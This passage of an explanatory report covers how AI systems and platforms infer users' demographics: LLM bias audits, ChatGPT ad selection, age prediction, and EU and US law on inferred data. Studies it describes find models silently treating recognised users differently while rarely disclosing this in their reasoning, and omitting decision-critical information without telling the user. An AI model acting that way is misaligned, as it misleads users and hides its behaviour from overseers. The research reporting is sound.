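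*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) included medical questions that clearly pass this test, because doctors had confirmed that the right answer didn't depend on the user's group. The table shows how Gemma 3 27B answered one question about whether to seek medical attention. Its answer was yes when it had no information about the user.

| How the model learned about the user | Woman | Non-binary person | Man |
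|---|---|---|---|
| Background instructions state the gender | No | Yes | No |
| The user states it | No | No | No |
| Background instructions give a name | No | No | Yes |
| The user gives a name | No | No | Yes |
| An earlier conversation by a real person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An earlier conversation written by a language model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(In the rows about names, the middle column covers names shared by men and women.) An auditor who used names would conclude that the model advises men to see a doctor and women to stay at home, while one who used real conversations would find no difference.

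This is a single question, chosen as an illustration, from a study that covered seven models and more than 10 million answers. The different kinds of cue produced similar answers on average, but explicit statements of the user's group led to larger gaps between groups than subtler cues did. Real chatbots mostly get the subtler kind, from earlier messages, so tests that state the user's group may overstate the bias that people meet in practice.

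### Tests on newer models

The models in those studies are small or no longer current. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether newer models behave differently with people they recognise. They told 24 models that the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. 22 of the models predicted their own behaviour less confidently with her than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16.

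In a larger test with 280 identities, Claude models showed 14 percentage points more suspicion toward the linguist Emily Bender than toward an average person when she made borderline requests, and 7 points less toward Askell. On average, being a famous AI researcher changed most measures by only about one or two points. The newest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity in under 3% of their written reasoning, so reading that reasoning would rarely reveal the change. The study covers famous individuals and their employers. It makes it more plausible that current models silently adapt to women or older people, but doesn't show how large that effect would be.

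*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of conversations with vulnerable users, found that GPT-4.1, by then an older model, agreed more with the beliefs women expressed than with those men expressed. The researchers call their subgroup findings exploratory because some groups were small, and the men and women may also have expressed different beliefs.

Chatbots that store notes about users can carry a guess from one conversation into the next. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested the effect of a note saying that the user prefers short, simple answers, using 100 scenarios and five models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. It found that the note can make models leave out information the user needs for a decision without telling them. In one answer about a generator and a garage, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left out both critical points. A preference for brevity isn't a demographic trait,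 but if a chatbot wrote the same note because it took someone for elderly or poorly educated, that person could lose safety information because of a stereotype.

### How ChatGPT selects an audience for ads

OpenAI says that ads in ChatGPT don't influence the answers, because they run on a separate system. That system makes its own guesses about what the user wants. Early reports described ads based only on the topic of the current conversation, but OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* now lists more signals. The system uses the current chat and basic details such as general location and language, even if ad personalisation is off. If it is on, the system can also use past chats, stored memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads.

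*Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, describes a relevance-weighted, second-price auction for choosing among eligible ads, but doesn't give a formula. In the usual version, the platform multiplies each bid by a relevance score, the highest result wins, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up. Suppose Walter asks ChatGPT about a present for his granddaughter. A stroller company bids $3 a click and has a relevance score of 0.5, and a knitting shop bids $5 with a score of 0.2. The stroller company wins by 1.5 to 1 and pays $2 (1 ÷ 0.5) if he clicks.

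As in Facebook's auction, these scores could skew an audience by gender or age without anyone choosing to. Advertisers would struggle to notice, because OpenAI reports only totals such as views and clicks.

Advertisers can influence the matching with "context hints", which describe the product, the people it helps or the conversations where it might be useful. OpenAI's *Create ad groups for ChatGPT* gives the example of running shoes for beginners training for their first 5K. OpenAI says these hints are not targeting rules and don't guarantee that an ad reaches a particular audience.

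Advertisers on ChatGPT can describe the people they want to reach. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) reports that the news site 404 Media bought two ads telling users that ChatGPT isn't private. In the targeting hint, 404 Media asked for people who were discussing privacy or asking about current technology. The test showed what an advertiser can enter, but not how closely the people who saw the ads fitted the description.

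Advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which OpenAI matches to accounts. According to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, an advertiser can use a list to include people, exclude them or change its bid for them, and the list must match at least 25,000 users. Cox reports that advertisers can still use shorter lists to exclude people. OpenAI told 404 Media that advertisers can't see who matched or pick out individuals, and that it usually deletes the uploaded files within 24 hours.

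The minimum size protects individuals but not groups. Jon Loomer's *Custom Audiences Come to ChatGPT Ads* noted that before custom audiences, advertisers could target by location but not by age or gender. Now a company that knows its customers' gender, or has bought a broker's guess, could upload one list of men and another of women. OpenAI lets advertisers multiply a bid by anything from 0.1 to 10, so a $3 bid could become $30 for the men and 30 cents for the women, although OpenAI has inferred nothing about either group.

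OpenAI says it doesn't show ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics, in temporary chats, or in accounts it believes belong to under-18s. It doesn't accept political ads, and personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. The help page has a heading about which user signals OpenAI does not use, but the list beneath it covers what advertisers never receive, such as chats, names, email addresses and sensitive information. That protects users from advertisers, but it doesn't rule out OpenAI's own system using a guess about, say, gender.

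Outsiders can partly test the system by sending it prompts. A site called ChatGPT Ad Library does this and, by its own count, has recorded more than 43,000 ads, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026), a summary of 404 Media's article. A researcher could ask the same question from accounts with different chat histories and compare the ads.

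### How platforms estimate who is under 18

YouTube and OpenAI both use behaviour to estimate whether a user is under 18, even if the user has given a date of birth. YouTube applies its model in several countries, including Australia, Brazil and the United Kingdom. The table combines the companies' descriptions with those in Kiplinger's *YouTube AI Age Verification*.

| | YouTube | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
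| Signals | Age of the account, viewing, searches | Stated age, age of the account, topics discussed, times of day, patterns of use |
| Changes for a user judged to be under 18 | No personalised ads, reminders to take a break, less repetition of some content in recommendations, no age-restricted videos | Limits on graphic violence, risky challenges, content about extreme beauty standards, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay; no ads |
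| Ways for an adult to appeal | Government ID, credit card or selfie | Live selfie or government ID |

An adult whom ChatGPT reclassifies as a minor keeps the account and gets an email asking them to verify their age. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an outside company, Persona, checks a selfie or identity document and deletes it within seven days. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but not the document, and it stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it. Reclassified users on the free plan who don't appeal will not see ads.

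OpenAI admits on the same page that age prediction "is not perfect", but gives no error rate. The evidence on YouTube's mistakes is anecdotal. Android Authority found many complaints on Reddit from adults YouTube had classed as minors, and PhoneArena's *Google is pushing its AI powered age verification to more YouTube users* mentions prompts on accounts that were more than 18 years old. People the system judged correctly have no reason to post about it, so these complaints can't show how common the mistakes are.

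A single error rate wouldn't be enough, because a company can miss fewer minors by wrongly flagging more adults, or the reverse. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. With a low cut-off, its system flags 95% of the minors and 10% of the adults. With a high cut-off, it flags 80% of the minors and 2% of the adults.

| | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Minors flagged | 95,000 | 80,000 |
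| Minors missed | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Adults wrongly flagged | 90,000 | 18,000 |
| Precision | 51% | 82% |

The low cut-off finds 15,000 more minors and inconveniences 72,000 more adults. Which cut-off is better depends on how harmful the unrestricted service is to a teenager and how much trouble an appeal causes an adult. Parents, users and regulators can't judge the choice unless they know both rates.

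Many errors will probably involve people close to the age limit. A 19-year-old student is likely to use YouTube more like a 17-year-old pupil than like a 40-year-old parent. Guesses from Facebook Likes were typically wrong by six or seven years, which is accurate enough to tell a teenager from a pensioner but not a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

### Australia's minimum age of 16

In Australia, people can lose their accounts because of a guess about their age. Since 10 December 2025, the law has required certain social media platforms to prevent under-16s from holding accounts. Children can give a false date of birth, so behaviour is one of the few clues a platform has without checking everybody. However, YouTube describes its model as deciding whether someone is over or under 18, so a user it correctly places under 18 may be 17 and entitled to an account.

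Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and more than 300,000 others by March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. These totals don't show how many of the accounts belonged to children, or how many children were still on the platforms. The regulator, eSafety, surveyed 898 parents and carers in January and February, but parents may not know about every account their children have. In *Is Australian Social Media Age-Gating Working?*, Howell (2026) reads eSafety's first compliance report as evidence of remarkably modest progress.

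*Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* reports that the regulator, eSafety, had significant concerns about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Two of the problems in its March compliance update, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), concern the design of the checks. Some platforms encouraged users who had already declared an age under 16 to take an age check, inviting children to replace an honest answer with a more favourable one.

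Some also let children repeat the same check until it estimated their age as 16 or over. If a check wrongly passes a 15-year-old 20% of the time, five independent attempts give that child a 67% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). Repeated selfies of the same face aren't fully independent, so the real figure may be lower, but first-attempt accuracy would still overstate how well the check keeps children out.

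It is too early to know whether the law benefits children. eSafety is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years, and its first report covers only the first three months.

### Childish interests as evidence of age

The main objection to these systems is that they treat people's interests as evidence of their age. OpenAI's signals include the topics people discuss, and YouTube uses what they watch and search for. Adults who love cartoons, collect toys or teach small children may therefore have to prove their age, while a 15-year-old who follows the stock market may pass as an adult.

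Walter's account is a week old and has played forty minutes of nursery rhymes. Suppose that 10% of users are minors, and that an account shows three habits, each three times as common among minors as among adults. If the habits are independent within each group, the odds that the user is a minor rise from 1:9 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. Now suppose the account is 15 years old, and that accounts of this age are 50 times as common among adults as among minors. The probability falls to about 6%. A long history can therefore keep adults with childish tastes from being classified as minors, but people like Walter, who have just joined or opened a new account for privacy, don't have one.

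The guess about Walter would be partly right, because his granddaughter watches on Saturdays. The protections would suit her that day but get in his way for the rest of the week.

Defenders of age inference can argue that the alternative is to demand an identity document or a face scan from everyone. In the earlier example, the high cut-off would indeed reduce the number of adults who have to prove their age from 900,000 to 18,000. But the platform would have to analyse the behaviour of all one million users to do this, and the adults it still asked for proof would disproportionately be those with unusual tastes or short histories.

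Those adults would also face the checks that inference is supposed to avoid. Greene, a privacy expert quoted in *YouTube’s selfie collection, AI age checks are concerning, privacy experts say*, said YouTube's options for appeal are "all bad". He was particularly concerned about political dissidents and victims of abuse, for whom identifying themselves online can be dangerous.

The reply is therefore more convincing for ChatGPT, where a misjudged adult loses some content but can keep using the service, than for a rule that closes accounts. It would be even more convincing if the companies published how many of the people they flag later prove to be adults. Counting successful appeals would give a minimum, because some misjudged adults never appeal.

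## What does the law allow?

EU law generally gives a guess about someone's religion, ethnicity or sexuality the same protection as a stated fact, even when the guess is wrong. US law has no such general rule, and the limits on how a company may use a guess depend on what it is advertising and where the person lives.

### When a guess is sensitive data in the EU

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), prohibits companies from processing special category data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. This category includes data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data about health or sexual orientation, but not age, gender or income. The guess that Walter is a woman between 25 and 34 is therefore ordinary personal data, but a guess that he is Catholic would be special category data.

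In August 2022, in case C-184/20, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data "revealing" a trait include data from which somebody can work it out, as well as data that state it. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required an ethics commission to publish officials' private interests online, and one official objected because these included his spouse's name, according to Faegre Drinker's *Court of Justice of the European Union Recognizes Inferred Special Categories*. A spouse's name doesn't state anyone's sexual orientation, but most readers will infer it. The Court held that EU data protection law also protects information that emerges from "deduction or cross-referencing", a phrase quoted in Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*. Bird & Bird's *What is in a name?* points out that the Court could have ruled more narrowly, because a name on its own doesn't concern sexuality.

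The second case, C-252/21, arose after Germany's competition authority barred Facebook in 2019 from combining users' accounts with records of their visits to other websites without their consent. A German court asked about visits to sites such as gay dating apps, political parties' pages and health sites. On 4 July 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) ruled that linking such visits to an account is processing of special category data if it can reveal a sensitive trait of the user or someone else. Visiting a site doesn't make the visit public, and pressing a "Like" button does so only if the user has knowingly chosen settings that let anyone see it.

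Under the same judgment, the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to learn it. If Walter looks up the times of Mass for a visiting friend and a platform labels him Catholic, the platform can't defend the label by showing that he is an atheist. In a 2024 case about a pharmacist who sold medicines on Amazon, the Court added that an order can be health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer.

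Under these rulings, a label such as "Catholic" is clearly sensitive data, but it is less clear when the clicks used to infer the label are sensitive too. Suppose 5% of users belong to a religion, and following a certain recipe page is three times as common among them as among other users. A follower of the page then has about a 14% chance of belonging to the religion. If that is enough to "reveal" religion, almost all engagement data are special category data, because most interests are at least slightly more common in some protected group. A lawyer's commentary on the Lithuanian case is titled *Is everything sensitive data?* (JD Supra).

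The EDPB's 2021 guidelines take a middle position. They treat an inference that someone will probably vote for a certain party as special category data, but not every large dataset from which a company could draw such an inference. This is workable, but the guidelines predate both rulings, and the Court has since made it harder for a company to argue that it never meant to infer anything.

### EU limits on advertising

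The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to others since February 2024, goes further than the GDPR. It bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses special category data, even if the user consents. It also bans ads based on profiling when the platform is "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor, though it doesn't require platforms to collect more data to find out. The European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

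Read with the Court's rulings, the first ban should cover many proxies. For example, a category based on changes in people's activity during Ramadan is hard to describe as anything but a guess about religion. The ban doesn't stop a platform from choosing an audience by gender, and it's uncertain how it applies to delivery systems. An embedding may contain enough information to predict someone's religion, even though nobody has extracted a label from it. The Act doesn't specify whether selecting an ad with that embedding "uses" special category data.

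Regulators have so far enforced these bans more through pressure than through penalties. Civil society organisations complained that advertisers on LinkedIn could target people by the LinkedIn groups they had joined, which might reveal their politics or health. The Commission then asked LinkedIn for information, and the company withdrew the option in the EU in June 2024. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, was for breaches of other duties, including the duty to maintain an adequate public archive of ads.

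Stricter rules have applied to political ads since 10 October 2025. An advertiser may use personal data to target an online political ad only if the data came from the person and the person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. Even with that consent, the rules ban profiling based on special category data and targeting people more than a year below voting age. The rules cover attempts to influence legislation as well as elections, so they could apply to a campaign like the Commission's ads on X.

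Google and Meta responded by ending all political advertising on their platforms in the EU, both targeted and untargeted, including untargeted ads from small parties that can't afford television.

Lawmakers may also narrow what counts as personal data. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments under which information would not be personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. An ad firm that holds a list of interests under a random number could then argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to it, even if another firm can connect the number to a name. In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers to reject this definition. A leaked draft of the package would also have limited special category data to data that reveal a trait directly, which would have largely undone the Court's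 rulings on inference, but the Commission left that change out of the published proposal.

### Discrimination by association

In *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising* (2020), the Oxford legal scholar Sandra Wachter connected privacy law, which controls what companies do with data, to anti-discrimination law, which covers how they treat people. She argued that treating someone worse because of an assumed affinity with a protected group can be discrimination, even if they do not belong to that group. Her argument responds to the defence that a label such as Facebook's "ethnic affinity" describes a taste rather than a person's ethnicity.

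EU case law offers some support for protecting people who are mistreated because of a group they don't belong to. In *Coleman* (2008), the Court of Justice held that an employer could not harass a woman over her son's disability. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company had installed meters about six metres above the ground, too high to read, in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town. A non-Roma shopkeeper there could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because the policy put her at the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours.

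If this reasoning applies to advertising, a white user could also complain when a landlord excludes them because of an inferred affinity with Black culture. Wachter saw a practical advantage in this, because victims wouldn't have to prove their ethnicity or disclose their sexuality in court, and a company couldn't escape liability by showing that its guess was wrong.

But the analogy is inexact because Coleman had a disabled child and the shopkeeper lived with the same high meters as her neighbours, whereas a platform may infer an affinity from a few songs. If every such inference counts as association, the concept could cover most marketing based on taste. A court might instead require that the label work as a proxy for the group, which would cover ethnic affinity but not, say, an interest in salsa dancing.

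EU anti-discrimination law has gaps. The ban on ethnic discrimination covers jobs, housing, and goods and services, but EU-wide protection for religion, age, disability and sexual orientation is mostly limited to work. The directive on equal access to goods and services for men and women explicitly excludes the content of advertising.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter also argues, with Brent Mittelstadt in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), that data protection law gives people too little control over conclusions drawn about them. People can see and correct the facts they provided, but have much less power over what a company infers from them. In a 2014 case about asylum applications, for instance, the Court of Justice ruled that applicants had a right to the personal data in their files but not to the officials' legal analysis of those data.

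Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a new right for "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain three things:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the decision;
3. whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

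The person could then challenge the inference. If an insurer inferred from Walter's searches that he had a small child and charged him more, it would have to justify using his searches at all and show how often such searches correctly identify parents. Using the same inference to show him a diaper ad probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

The proposal would leave companies, regulators and courts to decide what "acceptable" means, which is a moral judgement. Companies also object that explanations could expose trade secrets and help people game the system. A reasonable prediction can also be wrong. If 70% of users with a certain history are women, "70% likely to be a woman" is a well-founded estimate for all of them, including the men. A test of reliability would not help those men, but a test of relevance might.

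In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025, it ruled that people subject to such decisions must receive an understandable explanation of how their data were used, and that a court or regulator must decide any dispute about trade secrets. But these rights apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which most ads don't have.

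### US law depends on the product

Federal anti-discrimination law in the United States mostly covers particular areas of life, and each law has its own list of protected traits.

| Area | Main protected traits |
|---|---|
| Housing | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, having children |
| Credit | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, marital status, age, receiving public assistance |
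| Jobs | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, age (40 and over) |

This is why the Facebook settlement concerned housing ads. An advertiser that uses a guess about gender to sell shampoo breaks none of these laws. Even within the covered areas, an unintended skew is hard to challenge unless the law prohibits harmful effects as well as intentional discrimination. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on effects alone.

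The United States has no general federal privacy law, but many states have their own. California's law counts inferences as personal information if a company uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences or characteristics. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that companies must therefore disclose these inferences when consumers ask for their data, though companies do not have to reveal trade secrets.

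States differ on when an inference is sensitive. Colorado's rules explicitly include inferences that indicate a health condition, according to the advertising industry's summary in the Interactive Advertising Bureau and Network Advertising Initiative's *Application for Permission to File Brief of Interactive Advertising Bureau, Inc* (2026). Virginia's law refers to data "revealing" a diagnosis, which raises the same question the EU court had to answer. Californians can limit how a company uses sensitive information, but only if the company collects it to infer characteristics. In the EU, a company cannot use its purpose as a defence.

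The same brief points out that age, education and general location aren't sensitive by themselves under these laws. It presents this as good for privacy, because a clinic can advertise to people over 50 without knowing who is ill. That is a reasonable argument for using broad groups instead of individual health records. But because age isn't treated as sensitive, state privacy laws also do little to stop an advertiser from excluding people by age.

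### Insurance ads in California

Samantha Liapes, who was 48, sued Facebook because it hadn't shown her certain insurance ads. One life insurance ad went only to people aged 25 to 45, and others went only to men within certain age ranges. She had no life insurance and said she would have qualified. Her claim relied on California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which requires all businesses to treat customers equally. Courts have extended the act to arbitrary age discrimination.

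In September 2023, the California Court of Appeal reversed a trial judge's dismissal of *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc* (2023). California's Unruh Civil Rights Act prohibits intentional discrimination, and Facebook argued that its tools were neutral. The court disagreed because, according to the complaint, the tools used age and gender directly. Facebook required advertisers to set an age range and gender (the default was all adults) and advised those with mostly female customers to "set your audience to reach women and exclude men". It also allegedly used both traits itself to build lookalike audiences and decide who saw an ad. The court held that making ads more effective does not justify discrimination.

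The court also rejected a defence based on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for content that other people provide, because in its view Facebook had helped create the alleged discrimination and not merely passed on advertisers' messages. California's Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to Outten & Golden's *Supreme Court of California Denies Facebook's Request to Review Liapes v. Facebook*, a notice from Liapes's lawyers.

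The appeal court had to assume that Liapes's allegations were true, so it decided only that her case could continue. Its reasoning also gives little guidance on inferred attributes, because Facebook required users to enter their date of birth and gender, and the alleged discrimination relied on those fields. A platform that removed the fields and used proxies could argue that its system was neutral, even if the audiences hardly changed, as with Facebook's Special Ad Audiences. A plaintiff could present the skew in the audiences as evidence of intent, but under the Unruh Act a skew alone isn't enough.

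The 2026 case against Google tests how far the decision reaches. Richard Haynie and Constance Adler Galloway, both over 60, complain that Google let advertisers direct insurance and banking ads to younger people. On 11 June 2026, a court in Santa Clara County allowed their claim to proceed. Google asked a higher court to intervene, and its petition was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Google LLC v. Superior Court of California* (2026).

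Google's supporters say the order threatens ordinary marketing. The Act provides for at least $4,000 in damages per violation, so 1,000 people who each missed one ad could claim $4 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Application for Leave to File Amici Curiae Brief and Proposed Brief* (2026) describes a hypothetical pharmacy that promotes shingles vaccines to people over 50, for whom they are recommended, and a hypothetical diner that advertises its discount for older customers. The Chamber argues that if the diner may offer the discount, it should be allowed to tell the people who can use it.

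These examples are persuasive, but they are easier to defend than the conduct in dispute. A 30-year-old loses nothing by not hearing about a discount for pensioners, whereas Liapes says she could have bought the insurance. Courts may already be able to distinguish the two. The court in *Liapes* accepted age distinctions that a strong public policy supports, and cited an earlier ruling that a bank could offer older savers higher interest. Facebook didn't use that defence. Google does, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group that supports Google's petition.

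The foundation also objects to the court's use of Google's safeguards as evidence against it. Google restricts targeting for housing, jobs and some financial products, and the court inferred from this that Google knew its tools could be misused elsewhere. The foundation warns that this reasoning gives platforms a reason to "police nothing, know nothing". That risk is real, but if courts could not use safeguards as evidence of knowledge, a company could fix a known problem in one area and ignore it in another.

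Another worry, raised by ICLE (2023), a law and economics research centre, is that *Liapes* exposes platforms to lawsuits over the correlations with age or gender that any large advertising system will produce. The decision allows these correlations as evidence, but it relied mainly on the alleged direct use of age and gender. In *Does California’s Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, the law professor Eric Goldman makes the more basic criticism that the judges treated showing an ad as if it were selling the product. He adds that life insurers routinely set prices by age and gender.

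### Is choosing an audience free speech?

The industry argues that the First Amendment protects a speaker's choice of audience as well as the message. A magazine for retirees has always sold space to companies that want older readers, and the Washington Legal Foundation argues that choosing an audience is "part of the speech itself". It predicts that advertisers in California will stop tailoring ads by age while the case continues, and that older people will lose useful information about Medicare and discounts.

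The argument has limits, since free speech doesn't protect an ad for unlawful discrimination. In 1973, in *Pittsburgh Press*, the US Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped a newspaper from listing job ads under "male" and "female" headings, because the hiring discrimination they promoted was itself illegal. It is less clear whether the same applies when the insurance is open to everyone and only the advertising is selective. A platform also differs from a magazine in practice, since a 30-year-old can buy the retirees' magazine but can't ask to see ads that a platform has withheld.

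Cathy Gellis, in a post among Techdirt's *Targeted advertising stories*, argues that California contradicts itself. One state law may punish platforms for withholding ads because of age, while newer ones require them to withhold other content because of age. She concludes that the Constitution should protect platforms from both. But a state can consistently protect children from some material and adults from being excluded because of their age. The laws conflict in practice because a platform must estimate users' ages to obey the ones protecting children, and may then be sued over how it uses those estimates.

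### What users can see, correct or switch off

In the EU, people can ask for a copy of their personal data, including inferences about them, and have inaccurate data corrected. They can also object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must tell users the main reasons they are seeing each ad. The largest platforms must also offer at least one feed or ranking that isn't based on profiling.

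These rights can work for someone willing to sue, but few users will go to court over their ads. In Britain, which kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, the campaigner Tanya O'Carroll sued Meta for refusing to stop using her data for targeted ads. Meta settled in March 2025 and agreed to stop.

Californians can ask companies to disclose, correct or delete their personal information, and can opt out of its sale. They can also send a single request through a state website asking every registered data broker to delete their data, which is much easier than writing to hundreds of companies. Brokers have had to process these requests since August 2026, but the requests don't cover data a platform has collected directly from its own users.

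Switching off personalisation often leaves demographic targeting in place. When Meta introduced "less personalised ads" in the EU in November 2024, it still used people's age, gender, location and what they were looking at during their current visit. Since 2020, Facebook has let users disconnect their activity on other websites from their accounts, but this setting doesn't cover their activity on Facebook itself.

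Correcting a guess can mean giving up more information. Walter can remove the label "woman, 25 to 34" by telling the platform his real age and gender, which he might have preferred to keep private. The correction may not change his embedding, which has no gender field to edit.

Individual rights also do little to correct how a group is described. If thousands of grandparents have been counted as young mothers, correcting Walter's record removes only one of them from the audience profile. The published profile is usually not personal data, so nobody in the group has a right to have it corrected.
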